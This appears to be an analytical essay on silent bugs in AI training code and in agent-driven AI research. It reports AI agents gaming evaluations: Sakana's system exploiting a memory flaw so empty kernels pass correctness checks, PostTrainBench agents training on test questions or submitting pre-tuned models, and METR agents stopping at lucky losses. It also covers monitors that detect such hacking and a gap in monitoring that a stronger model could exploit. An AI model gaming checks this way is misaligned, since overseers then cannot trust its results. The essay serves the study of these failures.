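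Attention scores each earlier token by comparing its vector with the current token's vector, then applies softmax to the scores. Nanochat normalizes these vectors, which limits how far apart the scores can be. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors have length 1, so every score is between −1 and 1. If one of 100 tokens matches perfectly and scores 1 while the other 99 score 0, the matching token gets *e*/(*e* + 99) of the attention, or 2.7%. If the code first multiplies the scores by 5, the matching token gets 60%.

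The missing multiplier was a bug only if Karpathy meant to include one, which isn't clear. Adding it shortened the training time, which was enough for the loop to keep it either way. Another change added regularization to one set of weights, a design choice rather than a repair. gu-log reports that Karpathy called the gains real but not novel research. Both accounts are second-hand. The 11% covers all the changes together, so the multiplier's own effect could be small.

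A training-time target can also reward changes that nobody wants. Li and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined agents on a similar contest with nanoGPT, an earlier program by Karpathy. Some agents froze weights, and some stopped training as soon as they reached the target loss. Because the loss varies from step to step, a model stopped this way may have reached the target only by luck. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to tell these gains from real ones.

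### Can agents repair a bug when they know there is one?

Li and colleagues also built SilentTrain Bench, in which an agent receives training code with a silent bug and has to write a patch. The bugs come from the silent errors that Jiang and colleagues published with TrainCheck, and from the revision histories of libraries such as PyTorch, Transformers and DeepSpeed. Each version of the benchmark has ten tasks, and an agent has up to 24 hours per task.

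An agent wrote the tasks, and the early ones were easy. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, scored above 92 out of 100 on each of the first five versions. A language model that reviewed drafts of the group's benchmarks pointed out that two tasks, including one in which the code never cleared the gradients, used mistakes so familiar from programmers' forums that the models had probably memorized them.

The researchers then split the run in two. In one branch, they told the agent to use training jobs that last several hours, to build the tasks from complete source files instead of excerpts, and to grade patches by how the repaired code behaves. The other branch continued without help. The table shows the average scores on the version that the loop selected from each branch:

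| Model that wrote the patches | Without human guidance | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The loop selected the version on which Muse Spark did worst, so Muse Spark's score may exaggerate the difficulty. Nemotron wasn't used in the selection, and its score fell even more. The models did much worse when they had to find the fault in a whole project, which is where silent bugs usually are. However, the scores are rough because there were only ten tasks, with one attempt at each.

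Even the harder version is easier than real work in one respect, because the agent knows there is a bug. The benchmark also includes only bugs that lower the reported metric, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice reasoning text in its reward code. Its grading has to check more than whether performance recovered, because otherwise an agent could pass the stray-factor example by doubling the learning rate.

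*Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of general software rather than training code, ran the opposite test. It gave agents correct code and found that they often edited it anyway. The study also ran GPT-5 250 times on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, with five runs per task. The model submitted a patch every time, but on some tasks all five patches were wrong. Those wrong patches closely resembled one another, which suggests that the model misread the problem the same way each time. Rerunning an agent is therefore a weak check on its first answer. Eight tasks were not solved by any model in the study.

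### Searches that exploit a faulty evaluation

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the system kept a log of optimized kernels and combined the best ones in a final stage. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's.

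Users soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a news story. In the same story, Lucas Beyer of OpenAI said that Sakana's original code was subtly wrong. Sakana explained that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness checks. The company apologized and said it had since made the evaluation more robust, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

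Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised benchmark for such kernels, describes how an exploit of this kind can work. The generated kernel does nothing, which takes almost no time. The evaluation code then reads the output from reused memory, which may still hold a correct answer from another program. The kernel passes the correctness check and appears extremely fast. Other kernels on Stanford's list called existing library functions instead, or contained new code that never ran.

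The fault in Sakana's evaluation was a silent bug, and the search found it because exploiting it raised the score. A person who wrote an empty kernel would know that a 100-fold speedup was false, but the search was guided only by the score. Sakana's developers could have compared the claimed speeds with what the hardware can do, and Stanford now provides guidelines for making this comparison.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar set-up that the company regularly uses to test its models. A model receives code that trains a small network and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It reports that Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The comparison is only as reliable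 as the correctness checks, and a model that rewrites more of the code has more chances to find a gap in them.

Agents have also corrupted evaluations without touching the scoring code. Li and colleagues mention PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents fine-tune small models. Its developers had to re-audit the leaderboard because some agents had built training data around the test questions, and others had submitted an already fine-tuned model instead of fine-tuning the one they were supposed to start from.

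An agent's transcript should reveal such tricks, but language models don't yet find them reliably. Li and colleagues collected 169 transcripts of research runs with reward hacking for their benchmark HackBench. In 41 of them the agent hacked unprompted, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the hack. A typical transcript has 264 commands and over a million characters, and the model monitoring it has to name the one command that is part of the hack.

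The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are correct. A monitor that flags three commands, one of them the real hack, gets an F1 of 50. Because every transcript contains a hack, the test doesn't show how often a monitor would flag a run without one. Li and colleagues had to insert most of the hacks because agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

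### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. The agents had to write a paper of their own, and researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

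The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the software around the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to arbitrary data choices and broad conclusions from a few small experiments. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

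These rejections don't show that the agents' code had silent bugs, since the reviewers were grading papers. The logs contain one relevant episode, in which a late experiment seemed to reverse an agent's main finding, so the agent checked its statistics and found a silent error without help. It might not have checked as carefully if the error had supported its finding.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Unlike the CUDA Engineer, the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Automated reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones. However, the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the experiments. An automated reviewer that detects a silent bug would be of little use if the agent only added a caveat.

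### How much code agents write

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September, Campbell (2026) reported that Anthropic estimates Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work.

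METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly worked as an assistant to human researchers. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The measure of progress is also an index of benchmark scores, so it would miss the same defects that individual benchmarks miss.

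Anthropic's evidence for the quality of Claude's code can also miss silent bugs. Anthropic says that many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, and that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026. Another copy of Claude counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did the task and the user didn't have to correct it. A user who doesn't notice a silent bug won't correct it, so the session can still count as a success.

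Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so it uses Claude to review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Those bugs caused visible trouble in a running service, and silent bugs in training code may be harder to catch.

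If Claude's code has as many bugs per line as human code did, an engineer who produces eight times as much code also produces eight times as many bugs. A reviewer that removes a third of them leaves more than five times as many as before. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be much lower, because lines of code overstate the amount of new work and people still review some of the code.

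### Redwood's argument and the replies

After Anthropic disclosed an error in its reward code, Redwood Research argued that such errors will become more likely as companies hand over more development work to AI systems. It said that training easily compensates for many faults, which makes them hard to notice even if they harm the model's behavior. It also said that current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, and so "seem likely to miss issues like the above", while human oversight would be spread over more work.

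There is strong evidence that training can hide faults, as it did with Simon's half-frozen network and BLOOM's drifting copies. The evidence is mixed on whether agents attend mainly to what someone checks. The CUDA Engineer and the agents on PostTrainBench did, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did not.

No study cited here compares how well agents and people notice silent bugs in training code, so the claim that agents will miss more of them is still a conjecture. SilentTrain Bench has no human scores. People at Anthropic also failed to notice the reward-code error throughout the training of three models, so the human baseline may be low.

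The opposing argument is that agents can do the tedious work that people skip. In the earlier example, detecting a drop of 0.2 points took about 36 runs of each version. On a project like nanochat, where one run takes 1.8 hours, that would be 72 runs, or about 130 hours of computing. An agent could start and analyze these runs without help. Nobody could repeat a run like BLOOM's 72 times, because it lasted three and a half months, so this method works only for bugs that also appear at a small scale.

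Agents can also write the tests that take minutes, such as gradient checks and hash comparisons. They could also automate Redwood's audit of reward inputs, but only if someone tells them that reasoning text doesn't belong in those inputs.

Using several automated reviewers may help less than it seems. Three reviewers that each catch a third of the bugs would together catch about 70% if they worked independently, but only a third if they all missed the same bugs. The repeated wrong patches in *Confident and Wrong* suggest that copies of one model would catch closer to a third, and the eight tasks that no model solved suggest that using different models wouldn't fully fix this.

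### From one model to the next

A pipeline bug can carry over from one model to the next. Developers reuse the code, which is how Anthropic's error reached three models. They also reuse settings tuned on the old code, so a bug that those settings compensate for becomes harder to remove with each project that copies them. Training on transcripts from older models can also pass on behavior that a bug caused, even after developers fix the code.

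Automated research could also build on bugs in reward code. Li and colleagues point out that automatic scores on research tasks are the same kind of signal that developers use to train agents by reinforcement learning. If an agent exploits a fault in a scoring program and nobody notices, training on its scores will reinforce the exploit in the next model. They present this as a risk and do not report observing it.

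No documented case shows a defect growing from one generation to the next. CBOW's missing factor didn't get worse with time, and Stable Diffusion's noise schedule did more harm in later models only because developers used those models differently. The training error is only one possible cause of Mythos Preview's higher success rate on secret side tasks.

An unchanged bug can still do more harm if the models become more capable. Redwood gives the example of a company that monitors its models' activity but accidentally leaves out a small part of the traffic. A weak model would gain nothing from the gap, but a stronger one might learn about it and use it.

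Researchers could use small models to test directly whether a bug's effect grows during automated tuning. They would start two lines of development from the same code, insert a known bug into one, let agents tune both for several generations, and measure the gap between them after each generation. The experiment would need many seeds because the gap would probably be small at first.
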